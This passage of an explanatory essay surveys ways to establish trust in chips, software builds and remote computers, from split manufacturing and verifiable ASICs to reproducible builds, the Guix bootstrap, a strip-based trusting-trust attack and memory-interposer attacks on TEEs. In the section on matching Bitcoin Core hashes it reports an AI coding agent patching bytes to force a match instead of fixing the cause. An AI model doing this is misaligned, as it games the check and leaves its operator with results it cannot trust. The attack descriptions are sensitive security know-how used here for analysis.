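In May 2020 a senior Pentagon official told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. The department would adopt "zero trust", meaning it would not assume anything it bought was safe until someone had checked it. The inspector general's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (DoD OIG, 2022) records officials' explanation that an advanced factory needs specialists from all over the world, so it cannot meet the programme's security requirements and still compete commercially. Officials also said that no state-of-the-art factory had accreditation and that the accredited ones were falling further behind.

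The replacement was "quantifiable assurance". The team buying each custom chip would analyse the possible attacks, plan countermeasures, and justify any remaining risk. Specialists from a group of defence laboratories would check the analysis and the plan. The department missed a January 2021 legal deadline for the standards this required, and the NSA declined to help lead the work because it could not expand its staff and facilities in time. In April 2022 a deputy under secretary told the inspector general that the department could not plan a full transition until somebody had proved that the method gave enough protection.

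An independent panel recommended keeping the Trusted Foundry for classified components, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD releases findings from independent panel review of Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*. Current policy combines accreditation with evidence-based assurance. Under the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), its branches must still buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when such suppliers are available. More generally, they can use an accredited supplier, "evidence-based assurance", or another risk-based method that the head of the branch approves. The evidence can include test results, the chip's security features, precautions against counterfeits, and the use of an accredited supplier, which was once the requirement itself.

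The department is also paying for advanced chip manufacturing in the United States. In September 2024 it and the Department of Commerce awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme that MeriTalk reported would improve commercial plants so that they could also produce chips for national security. Intel announced in 2026 that it had finished an earlier programme, RAMP-C, in which defence contractors and commercial customers made prototypes with its advanced 18A process. Intel presents Secure Enclave as the way to move from those prototypes to large-scale production. It calls this manufacturing "trusted" but does not explain in its announcement how anyone will check the chips. The arrangement improves access to advanced chips more clearly than it reduces the need to trust Intel.

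### Giving each factory part of the design

Split manufacturing lets a buyer use an untrusted factory without showing it the whole design. It has four steps:

1. The designer completes the blueprint and divides it at one of the layers of wiring.
2. An advanced foundry receives the lower part and makes the transistors and the lowest wires.
3. The foundry sends the unfinished wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many chips, to a trusted factory.
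4. The trusted factory adds the upper wiring, which completes the circuits.

Upper wires are usually thicker than lower ones, so an older factory can make them. Dividing the blueprint at a lower layer hides more of the design, but the trusted factory then has to make finer wires and align them more precisely with the foundry's work.

The advanced foundry sees all the gates, but many of their wires lead to a layer missing from its part of the design. If ten gates have hidden outputs, ten have hidden inputs, and each output goes to a different input, there are 3,628,800 ways to connect them. With twenty of each, there are about 2.4 × 10^18.

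This hinders a targeted trojan such as A2, the capacitor described in the last section that switches on a processor's full privileges. A2's designer has to know which of many identical storage cells holds the privilege bit, and the wires that would identify it are missing. A foundry can still do damage without knowing this, for example by making the transistors wear out early. It may also recognize some blocks by their shape, such as a memory, which has a very regular layout.

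The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a programme called Trusted Integrated Chips in 2011 to try the method, aiming to use the best foreign factories for transistors while keeping the design secret. Vaidyanathan, Das and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported results in *Building Trusted ICs Using Split Fabrication* (2014). They divided 130 nanometre test chips just above the first layer of wiring. The chips worked, and were only negligibly larger and slower than chips made entirely in one foundry. This showed that two factories can make one chip, though the test used 130 nanometre technology, which was already old. In 2015 GAO included alternative manufacturing approaches among the department's longer-term options and noted that all of those options had risks and limitations.

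### Guessing the hidden wires

The missing connections are easier to find than the number of possible connections suggests, because layout software puts connected gates close together to keep the wires short. The attack in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013) exploits this by joining each loose output to a nearby loose input. It recovered 96% of the missing connections in a set of small standard test circuits.

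At a 96% success rate, an attacker copying a chip with 500 hidden connections would get about 20 wrong, and the copy would probably not work. But an attacker planting a trojan may need only one particular wire, and would usually guess it correctly. The test circuits were far smaller than a processor, however, and the designer had divided them into separate blocks, which gives the attacker extra clues. Yujie Wang, Rajendran and colleagues later developed a stronger attack on designs without such blocks in *The Cat and Mouse in Split Manufacturing* (2016).

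Both groups also proposed defences. Rajendran and colleagues swapped the positions of some connection points so that the nearest one would be the wrong match, choosing the swaps that would do most to corrupt an attacker's copy. Wang and colleagues moved some of the gates themselves. These changes lengthen wires, which makes the chip slower or larger. They defeat the attacks the designers had in mind, but a better method of guessing could still succeed.

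Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues (2013), in *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing for Obfuscation*, wanted a security guarantee that held however the attacker guessed. They assumed that the attacker has the complete circuit diagram and sees every gate on the chip, but cannot see the hidden wires that would show which gate on the chip corresponds to which gate in the diagram. A gate in the diagram is *k*-secure if, given all the visible wiring, at least *k* gates on the chip could be that gate. A circuit is *k*-secure if every gate in it is.

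For example, suppose a processor's privilege bit is in one of eight storage cells, and an attacker can't tell from the visible wiring which one. The cell holding the bit is then 8-secure. An attacker who picks one cell has a one in eight chance of being right. Attacking all eight takes eight times as many extra parts, which makes the trojan easier to detect. One in eight may still be good odds for the attacker, because a trojan with a trigger will probably stay unnoticed even in the wrong cell.

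Designers raise *k* by hiding more wires, which costs more. Calculating *k* is hard for large circuits because it requires finding how many ways the visible part fits into the diagram. The definition covers how gates connect but not where they are, so the guarantee holds only if the designer places the gates without regard to the hidden wires. Otherwise, Rajendran's attack could reveal which gate is which.

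### Withholding a key

A designer can also hide part of a chip's function from the foundry. In logic locking, the designer adds gates so that the chip works correctly only with a secret key, which a trusted party loads after manufacture. An XOR gate, for example, passes a signal through unchanged if the key bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1. A foundry that doesn't know the key can't be sure what the circuit does.

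Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TroLLoc*, combined locking with a layout that leaves little room for extra parts. Each measure has weaknesses on its own. Machine learning can often predict key bits from the structure of the surrounding circuit, much as a gate's position reveals its wires. Dense layouts still leave some space, and A2 may need only about 20 of the small slots where designers place cells. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, tested more than 60 layouts of three circuits and found that even the effective defences left an attacker tens to thousands of ways to insert a trojan. Wang and colleagues report that their combined method resisted both key prediction and attempts to insert trojans, but they ran the tests themselves and used known attacks.

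The Pentagon has used a related idea. Some of its chips are programmed with their sensitive functions after the factory has finished them. It has also funded Intel and the chip company Qorvo to develop products that combine several small chips from separate production lines, so that a secure line can make the sensitive parts. Both measures keep secrets from a commercial foundry, but the foundry can still tamper with the parts it makes.

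### A slow chip that checks a fast one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposed letting an untrusted foundry make the whole fast chip and then checking the chip's answers. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one job.) The fast chip does a calculation and produces a proof that the answer is correct. A slow chip from a trusted, older factory checks the proof and rejects the answer if the proof fails.

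The proof is an exchange of messages between the two chips. Suppose the fast chip claims that the formula 2x + 3xy + 1 adds up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. It first sends the sum over y, which is 7x + 2. The slow chip tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 2 and 9, which add up to 11 as claimed. It then picks a random x, say 5, for which 7x + 2 is 37. The fast chip puts x = 5 into the original formula and sends the result, 15y + 11. The slow chip tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 11 and 26, which add up to 37. It then picks a random y, say 4, for which 15y + 11 is 71. The slow chip now calculates the original formula for x = 5 and y = 4 on its own and gets 71, so it accepts the claim.

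Suppose the fast chip had claimed 12. It would have to send a different first formula, such as 8x + 2, to pass the first test. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula matches the true one for at most one value of x. Unless the slow chip picks that value, the fast chip's next claim will also be false, and the final calculation will almost certainly expose it. If the slow chip chooses from about 2^61 numbers, the chance of picking such a value in each round is tiny.

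Adding up four cases directly would be easier, but with 30 variables there are more than a billion cases, and the conversation takes only 30 rounds and one final calculation. The full method describes a computation as layers of additions and multiplications. It uses such conversations to reduce a claim about each layer to a claim about the layer below, until the claim is about the inputs, which the slow chip has. The conversation's security is proved by a theorem, whereas the security of digital signatures relies on unproved assumptions. The proof requires that the fast chip cannot predict the slow chip's random choices.

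### When the check pays for itself

The fast chip does much more work than the calculation alone requires. For a layer of 1,024 gates, the two chips exchange messages in about 20 rounds, and the fast chip has to process the whole layer in each. The scheme is worthwhile only if both chips together use fewer resources than a trusted chip would use to do the calculation directly.

This is possible because chips from old factories are so inefficient. As a rule of thumb, a circuit's area grows with the square of the size of its smallest features, and its energy use grows with the cube. Wahby and colleagues compared a trusted 350 nanometre factory with an untrusted 7 nanometre one. The features differ by a factor of 50, so the older chip would need about 2,500 times the area and 125,000 times the energy for the same circuit. Proofs can therefore add a lot of area and energy without cancelling the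 newer chip's advantage.

Their design, Zebra, matched or beat direct calculation on the trusted chip for some sizes of two problems, a transform used in signal processing and cryptography and an operation on an elliptic curve. The gains were small, however, and the team estimated them from design software and projections because it did not manufacture the chips. Zebra also helps only when the calculation is large and consists of additions and multiplications that can run in parallel in few layers. Few everyday programs have this form. An operating system, for example, constantly makes decisions that depend on earlier ones.

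Zebra's accounts also left out precomputation, the work a trusted party does beforehand to prepare the checks. Wahby, Ji and colleagues included it in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (2017). Their improved design, Giraffe, could save work when it ran as few as several tens of copies of a calculation at once, and it handled calculations 500 times larger than earlier systems.

The slow chip can reject a wrong answer but cannot make the fast chip produce a right one, so a trojan could stop the fast chip from working at a chosen moment. A trojan could also leak the data the fast chip processes, for example through the chip's power use, while it still gives correct answers and valid proofs.

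### What each approach takes for granted

The approaches differ in their residual assumptions and in what they leave uncovered even when those assumptions hold.

| Approach | Residual assumption | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited supplier | Its owners and cleared staff are honest and competent | Loss of the supplier |
| Split manufacturing | The factory adding the upper wires is honest and does not share the design with the first, and the layout does not reveal it | Untargeted sabotage, refusal to work |
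| Logic locking | The people who hold the key keep it secret, and nobody can deduce it | Untargeted sabotage, refusal to work |
| Verifiable chips | The older factory made the checking chip honestly, and its random choices are unpredictable | Leaks, refusal to work, unsuitable calculations |

In split manufacturing, a foundry that can buy a finished chip could take it apart, learn the upper wiring and add a trojan to the next batch without an accomplice. Keeping the two factories apart therefore protects the first production run better than later ones, unless the designer changes the layout each time.

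Verifiable chips make good use of the factories that governments already trust. Most accredited US plants could not make the advanced processors that the Pentagon wanted, but an old plant can make a checking chip. The person who needs the answer can also own that chip. If agent B sent agent A a result with such a proof, A could check it on its own hardware without knowing which factory made B's processor. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) applied this kind of proof to small neural networks, the type of program behind language models. The proof would show A that B calculated that answer correctly, but not that B kept A's data private.

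## Rebuilding software from a few hundred bytes, 2013 to 2026

Software is easier to check than chips because a check on one copy of a file holds for every identical copy. In 2009, however, Wheeler could not reproduce the GCC binaries in Fedora, because the distributors had not recorded everything that went into the build. Fedora is a Linux distribution, a collection of thousands of programs that a project compiles and ships together as an operating system. Most people install these ready-made binaries and never compile anything, so they rely on the computers that did the compiling, even if experts have read all the source code.

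A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code, tools and instructions gets identical bytes, so other people can repeat it and compare the results. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) traces the idea to the company Cygnus, which made GCC and other free tools reproducible in the 1990s but became known for it only 25 years later. Meanwhile, many programmers came to think reproducible builds were not feasible for a whole distribution.

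Bitcoin and Tor users revived the idea. The developers of Bitcoin Core, the main program for running Bitcoin, made their builds reproducible in 2011 so that users could check that nobody had altered the program to steal their coins. Tor Browser, which hides its users' location, followed in 2013 because its developers feared attacks aimed at those users. That year Jérémy Bobbio led a discussion at the annual conference of Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, and its volunteers began to track which of their packages other people could reproduce. (A package is a program or library in the form in which a distribution ships it.)

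### Why two builds differ

Most differences between builds are harmless. Drexel and colleagues counted 422 documented causes as of November 2023. About 30% were timestamps, such as the date a tool writes into a manual page. Another 17% involved randomness, such as a tool packing files into an archive in random order, and 16% were directory names, as in Wheeler's test on GCC.

Programmers usually fix these problems in the build tools. Many tools now accept a fixed date to use instead of the current time, and GCC can record shortened directory names. Other problems have to be fixed one at a time. In early 2026 Jeremy Bicha noticed that GNOME Clocks, an alarm clock program, had stopped being reproducible because its sound files received a new serial number in every build. He fixed it by creating the files with a different audio tool, according to the February report from Reproducible Builds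 (2026), the project that coordinates this work.

These small fixes matter because a backdoor could hide among harmless differences. Nobody will examine every difference each time if two builds of a program always differ in a few hundred places, but if the builds normally match exactly, a single changed bit is enough to raise suspicion.

### Comparing results

A reproducible build gives no protection until someone repeats it. Most distributions that do this systematically use rebuilderd, a program the developer kpcyrd began in 2019. Levsen (2026) explains in *reproduce.debian.net* that Debian records the exact versions of the tools used to build each package. Rebuilderd fetches those versions from an archive, rebuilds the package in an isolated environment, and compares the result bit for bit with the file Debian distributes.

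The table shows the share of packages that rebuilders could reproduce. The Debian figures come from Levsen and cover packages for ordinary PC processors. The others come from Fedora (2025), Arch Linux's *Reproducible status* and, for Nix's collection of more than 80,000 packages, the February report from Reproducible Builds. The projects do not all count the same way, so small differences between their figures mean little.

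| Distribution | Date | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| Debian, next release (forky) | May 2026 | 97.2% |
| Debian, current release (trixie) | May 2026 | 95.6% |
| Debian, security updates for trixie | May 2026 | 82.7% |
| Nix packages | 2025 | over 90% |
| Fedora 42 | June 2025 | about 90% |
| Arch Linux | Undated | 86.3% |

Security updates did worse than the rest of Debian, although only 15 source packages were responsible. Drexel and colleagues reported 75.8% for Arch Linux as of November 2023. Fedora set a rough goal of 99%.

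Debian has also begun to enforce reproducibility. In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that the software that prepares Debian's next release would block new packages that can't be reproduced and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Packages that were already failing can stay for now, and maintainers can ask for exceptions. Levsen argued that reaching 100% reproducibility was "a political decision and nothing technical".

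Outside the distributions, the figures are much lower. *No Snake Oil*, a study by Jens Dietrich, Spencer Sun and colleagues described in the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026), covered 12,180 popular releases in Python, the usual language for programs that work with AI. Two automatic tools rebuilt the releases, and only 15.4% and 19.1% of their results were identical to the published files. When the researchers ignored differences that their own program classed as harmless, they could match 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had used equivalent source code. Anyone who accepts such a match also has to trust that program. So if agent B runs a Python program, agent A often won't be able to confirm by simple comparison that B's files came from the published source.

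Builds also become harder to repeat over time. The same July report describes a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, in which researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once reproduced. Of these, 83% still built, and 94% of those were still identical. Most failures happened because a component the build needed was no longer available.

Most users don't rebuild software themselves, so they rely on people who do. In May 2026 Debian had five or six independent rebuilders, Arch Linux about five, and Fedora one. Levsen, who runs one of Debian's, asked his audience to set up more: "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" The program debian-repro-status shows Debian users how many of their installed packages a rebuilder has reproduced. On the computer in Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 packages had failed. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) presents a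 system for Nix that collects results from many separate builders. If A needs to check a package on B's computer, it can ask several rebuilders and compare their answers, which is faster than repeating the build.

### What a match proves

A match between a rebuilt binary and the distributed one shows that a particular set of tools produces that binary from a particular source. This is enough to catch a backdoor that an attacker adds by breaking into a distributor's build computer, because other people's rebuilds will lack it.

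In the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software, the attackers' program waited on the build computer for the compiler to start and then rewrote a source file. The finished product therefore contained a backdoor that was missing from the company's stored source code. Unlike Thompson's backdoor, this one did not need to copy itself into new compilers, because the attackers' program stayed on the build computer. Rebuilding the software on a clean computer would have given a different result, but only SolarWinds could have done that, because it did not publish its source code.

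A match is no evidence that the source is harmless. In 2024 attackers hid a backdoor in test files that came with xz, a widely used compression program, and arranged for the release's build scripts to activate it. Anyone who repeated the build from the released files would have reproduced the backdoor. Somebody has to read the source code, and it has to be the same code that the rebuilders use, which is often hard to establish for Python packages. The July report also covers *VCAligner*, in which researchers tried to match each of 2,984 releases to the exact version it came from in the project's public history. The usual method, which relies on version labels, failed for about 15% of them.

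A match also doesn't show that the tools are clean. Drexel and colleagues point out that if every rebuilder uses the same compromised compiler, their results will match and all contain the malicious code. Thompson's compiler would pass this test, since everyone who used it to build login from clean source would get the same backdoor.

In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, which the February report summarizes, Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus propose a way to avoid repeating the build. They run the compiler inside a special virtual machine that also produces a cryptographic proof that a given compiler turned a given source into a given binary. B could send this proof to A with the program, much as a fast chip can send a slow one a proof of its answer. But the proof would be valid even if the compiler were infected, because it only shows which compiler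 ran.

### A seed that a person can read

Building a whole distribution from source code requires some programs that already work, including a compiler. These ready-made binaries are called the bootstrap seed. The developers of the GNU Guix distribution want to build everything from source. According to *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, a page in the Guix manual, Guix's seed used to total about 250 megabytes and included GCC, the standard C library and the shell (the program that runs typed commands). The page describes inspecting that much machine code as "next to impossible".

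Guix's developers reduced the seed in three steps, announcing the third in a 2023 blog post, *The Full-Source Bootstrap*. More than 22,000 packages now trace back to a single 357-byte program called hex0.

Hex0 reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, skips any comments, and writes out the corresponding bytes. Programmers often write machine instructions in hexadecimal, which has sixteen digits (0 to 9 and a to f), so two digits represent one byte. Hex0's own source code is a file of this kind. One line contains the digits 58, with a comment explaining that this instruction gets the number of arguments, the information the user supplied when starting the program.

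Hex0 can build itself from this file, but a reader can check it for Thompson's attack by eye. The source and the binary contain the same 357 numbers in the same order, one as text and the other as bytes, so a patient person could compare all 714 digits with the binary. A compiler makes thousands of choices that a reader cannot follow this way. Someone who knows the processor's instructions can also read what each one in hex0 does. For these reasons, the developers count the binary itself as source code. The reader still needs a program to display the bytes, but can use several unrelated ones.

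The rest of the system follows in stages:

1. Hex0 builds hex1, and a series of small tools follows. Each accepts a more convenient notation than the one before, ending with M2-Planet, which can compile simple C.
2. M2-Planet builds Mes, which runs programs in the language Scheme. Mes consists of about 5,000 lines of simple C.
3. Mes runs a C compiler written in Scheme, which builds a modified version of the Tiny C Compiler, the program Wheeler used for his first test.
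4. Tiny C builds other basic tools and helps to build GCC 2.95.3, an old version.
5. Further steps lead to GCC 4.9.4, and then to the compilers that build the rest of Guix.

The developers need old versions to start from almost nothing, because newer ones depend on more software. GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0 in 2013, and the standard C library has required Python since 2018.

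Camlboot applies the same idea to OCaml, whose compiler builds CompCert but has not been proved correct, and checks the result with a second compiler. Laurent Huberdeau's pnut, also in the February report, is a C compiler that can be built from readable source files with any standard Unix shell. Its users have to trust a shell, but they can choose between several and compare the results.

### What remains outside the 357 bytes

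The Guix bootstrap still uses a binary of about 25 mebibytes (MiB), some 73,000 times the size of hex0. It is a ready-made copy of Guile, another program that runs Scheme, and Guix uses it to run the first builds. A malicious copy could alter the files it handles. The developers acknowledged in 2023 that they still had to remove it, and they hoped to rewrite some of the early tools to run on Mes instead.

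The bootstrap also left out the Linux kernel. Every step ran on an already compiled kernel, which could change a file as a program read it. The processor could do the same. The 2023 version worked only on Intel-type processors, and the developers were still working on support for ARM and RISC-V.

Users must still trust the source code too. Readers can check hex0 in an afternoon, but the later steps include several versions of GCC, each far too long to check as carefully.

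### An attack through a tool that does not compile

In July 2026, Malka, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* what an attacker could do with an ordinary seed. They chose NixOS, a distribution built from the Nix packages. Its seed contains about twenty prebuilt programs, and they replaced one of them, strip, in their own copy.

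Strip removes names and other information that a finished program does not need to run. It does not read source code or generate machine instructions. But NixOS runs it by default at the end of every package build, with permission to change the finished files, so a malicious copy could add code to almost every program.

According to Malka and colleagues, a tool can carry this kind of attack if it meets three conditions:

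1. The system relies on a ready-made copy of the tool before building the tool from source.
2. An earlier copy of the tool modifies a newly built copy.
3. The modified copy later does the same job.

Strip meets all three. The builders start with the seed's copy of strip, which the attacker has altered. They compile a new strip correctly from clean source code, but the old strip then processes the new one, as it does every finished program, and adds the malicious code. When the builders later compile strip again with their new tools, the infected copy processes that one too. By the end, the system no longer refers to any file from the seed, but its strip is infected and infects the programs built afterwards.

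The attack through strip never reads source code, so unlike Thompson's backdoor, it does not depend on how that code is worded. It also works on programs written in C, Rust, Go and other languages, since they all compile to the same kind of file.

The added code was harmless and printed a message when someone ran an infected program. Malka and colleagues used the altered seed to build the 1,199 packages in the NixOS graphical installer, and all of them built successfully. Of the 3,791 programs they could run from the command line, all printed the message except the web browser Firefox, whose build instructions turn off strip. They then ran the distribution's own tests, which operate a complete system in a virtual machine, open graphical programs and install NixOS from scratch, and none failed.

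This is strong evidence that the attack can spread through one complete build of a real distribution without breaking it. It is weaker evidence of how long the attack would last, because the researchers did not follow it through years of updates. They also assumed that the attacker could replace a file in the seed, either by breaking into the system that produces it or by persuading the maintainers to accept a new one.

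Malka and colleagues also note that their prototype works only on some kinds of program file and one type of processor, and that it leaves out shared libraries, which are files of code that many programs use. They add that other distributions are built differently and may not run strip by default. They deliberately made the prototype easy to detect, and warn that a real attacker could keep the code inactive until it reached a particular target.

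The researchers examined nearly forty tools from the seed and found that patchelf, like strip, meets the three conditions. Patchelf changes where a program looks for its libraries. The programs cp and install, which copy finished files into place, might also meet the conditions, depending on how each package installs itself. Tools such as make, which only starts other programs, do not normally rewrite finished programs.

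### Why rebuilding misses it, and what would not

Suppose ten people rebuild a NixOS package to check it, all starting from the altered seed. They all use an infected strip and get the same infected file. The package counts as reproducible, and its source code, build instructions and records of tools are all genuine. If A asks ten such rebuilders about B's software, it learns no more about the seed from their agreement than from one answer.

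Wheeler's method fails in a similar way if the person doing the check changes only the compiler. The same strip program processes the files on both sides and adds the same code to each, so they still match in the final comparison.

A rebuild from a different seed should catch the attack, as long as the attacker has not altered that seed too. One build would then use a clean `strip`, and the results would differ. This applies Wheeler's reply to Evron by treating the whole set of build tools as the "compiler" to be replaced. The two sets of tools would have to give identical results when both are clean, which is much harder to achieve than repeating a build with the same tools.

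One person has done this for a single important program, the main program of Bitcoin Core. 0xB10C (2026) reported in May, in *Matching Hashes*, that he had built it with Nix and obtained exactly the file that the project had released, which its developers build with Guix. Nix and Guix have separately constructed tools and separate bootstraps, so if only one of them had added a backdoor to the program, the files should not have matched.

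The result is less conclusive than it sounds. Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI programming agent, did most of the work with about a week and a half's worth of subscription use, and 0xB10C did not review its roughly 80 sets of changes. In some places Claude Code replaced a few bytes with the ones needed for a match instead of removing the cause of the difference. At one point it had judged that a proper solution would take several days. Those bytes are too few to hide a large backdoor, but someone would have to examine them before relying on the match.

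The other remedy is to remove strip from the seed. Malka and colleagues describe the Guix bootstrap as an answer to the problem "at its root". Guix builds its first strip from source code, so no ready-made copy exists to infect it. An attacker would instead have to put the malicious code in the 25 MiB driver, the kernel, the processor or source code that people can read.

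## Hardware that certifies what a computer is running, 2015 to 2026

Agent A can rebuild P to learn which bytes P's source code should produce, but not which bytes are running on agent B's computer, because B's operator controls the operating system that would report them. Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software a distant computer is running. Older PCs could produce one with a separate security chip. In 2015 Intel began selling processors with SGX (Software Guard Extensions), which lets a program run in a protected area of memory that even the operating system cannot read, known as a trusted execution environment (TEE).

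### From a secret in the chip to a certificate

Suppose B runs P in a TEE and A asks for proof. The details differ between makers, but the exchange usually goes like this:

1. During manufacture, the maker puts a secret in the chip. The chip derives a signing key from it, called the attestation key, and the maker issues a certificate that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When P starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded into the protected area. This hash is called the measurement.
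3. A sends B a new random number. The processor puts that number, the measurement and the version of its own built-in software in a report, and signs the report with the attestation key.
4. A checks the signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the maker's root certificate, which the maker publishes.
5. A compares the measurement with the one it expects. If P's build is reproducible, A can work out the expected value from the source code.

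The random number stops B from sending an old report, but B could still pass A's question to another machine that does run P, then answer A's later messages with a different program. To prevent this, P can put the public key for its encrypted connection in the report. A then knows that a connection using that key is with P, as long as the matching private key never leaves the TEE.

SGX was designed to protect part of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others, so customers can move existing software into it with few changes. Nvidia extended this protection to its graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the system encrypts the link between processor and GPU, and A receives a report from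 each. The GPU releases the session keys only after the checks succeed.

An agent needs a longer series of measurements. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* describes Omega, a system in which the processor measures a small monitor program before the virtual machine starts. The monitor then compares each component that loads after it with a stored reference value. When the agent finishes a task, Omega adds measurements of the input, the user's policy and the result to the report. A's confidence in these later checks and measurements depends on the monitor, and its confidence in the monitor depends on the processor's report.

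The chain ends at the manufacturer. Intel runs the registration and provisioning services that attestation of its chips depends on. If Intel certified a key that was not in any chip, by mistake or under a secret government order, whoever held the key could sign a report about any software and A's checks would all succeed. The certificate also doesn't show that the chip is free of trojans. AMD has a foundry make its processors, so anyone who accepts AMD's certificate also relies on the foundry.

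### Three attacks on the memory

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that began outside the processor. The processor encrypts a TEE's data as it travels to and from the computer's memory modules. In current server chips the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. Someone who can watch the traffic can therefore learn what known values look like when encrypted and recognize them later. Intel's earlier SGX chips for ordinary PCs changed the encryption with every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the switch to deterministic encryption allowed the protected memory to grow from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

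All three attacks used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attackers also needed control of the operating system, which the machine's owner normally has. The interposers in the first two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, cost between $50 and $1,000, according to the test equipment maker Keysight (2025).

| Attack | Memory type | What the researchers obtained |
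|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD chips |
| WireTap | DDR4 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | An Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and secret keys from a program in an AMD virtual machine |

SC Media reported in *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* that the WireTap attack extracted a key in 45 minutes. Chuang and colleagues built their attack, TEE.fail, for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The machine they took the key from had Intel's best security rating, "UpToDate", at the time.

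With that key, they could sign a report about any software on any computer. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU programs without any protection while the checks succeeded. The signatures were mathematically sound, but the assumption that the key had stayed in the chip was false. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, though a careful forger would leave little evidence.

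### The makers' reply and the changes in 2026

Intel and AMD answered that they had never promised protection against people with physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's earlier position that such attacks were out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations. After the first two attacks, Intel had cited its own 2021 paper on the limits of the encryption and added that a stronger memory setting in its newer processors could help against attacks like Battering RAM.

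In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier conceded that an attacker needs physical access to the machine, but objected that TEEs are meant to keep out exactly this kind of attacker. The makers did document this limit, and it matters little to a customer who trusts a cloud company's physical security but not its software. For a customer who bought the technology to avoid trusting the operator at all, it removes most of the benefit.

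Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, concluded that waiting for robust hardware fixes was "not realistic as of 2026". Intel instead began to offer a way to check who owns a machine. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) acknowledge in a July draft standard, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, that an attestation report does not identify a machine's operator. They propose that the owner, such as a cloud company, sign a separate statement giving the machine's unique number. The verifier then checks that this number matches the one in the report.

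Sakurai's own scheme works similarly for chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, and adds about five milliseconds to a check. Even someone with a stolen attestation key would fail the check, because the maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from, and no trustworthy owner has endorsed that chip.

These schemes add the owner as a second root of trust, and the owner must keep its statements up to date. In Intel's tool an endorsement lasts five years by default, so if a cloud company sells a machine without withdrawing its endorsement, the buyer could still have a valid one. The draft recommends shorter periods.

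AMD may have changed its position more. In December 2025 it released fixes for a different attack that needed physical access, although it still classed that attack as outside its threat model in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. StorageReview lists "physical and side-channel attack mitigations" among the features of AMD's next server processor, Venice, along with an attestable record of each chip's manufacturing history. AMD planned to launch the largest version in the last quarter of 2026 and to have the full range on sale in 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*. Neither description explains which physical attacks Venice resists, so independent tests will have to show whether an interposer still works.

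The makers' defence does not cover two other attacks from 2026, which needed no physical access. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, which let a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which an older AMD server chip derives its attestation keys. The chip calculates a new key from this secret after every security update, so someone who has the secret can also calculate the new keys and pretend to have installed the update.

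### When the other party owns the machine

If B's operator rents a computer from a cloud company, the operator cannot reach the memory slots, but A needs to trust the company not to help the operator. If the operator owns the computer, the person A is checking has all the access that the 2025 attacks required, and as much time as they like.

In many blockchain projects, anyone can join with their own computer as long as it produces a valid attestation. Chuang and colleagues showed that the operator of a machine in BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars' worth of Ethereum transactions each month, could steal its secrets and profit from other people's trades without detection. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, they demonstrated this on a test copy rather than the live system. In Secret, a network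 for private contracts, every machine held the same master key. Chuang's team extracted one machine's private key, which was enough to obtain it.

A may be at risk even if B has never opened a computer, because B could buy a key that somebody else extracted. Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 machines, and each has an independent one in 100,000 chance of reaching an owner who extracts its key. The chance that at least one key has been extracted is about 63%. The maker can revoke a stolen key only after learning of the theft, which the thief has good reason to hide.

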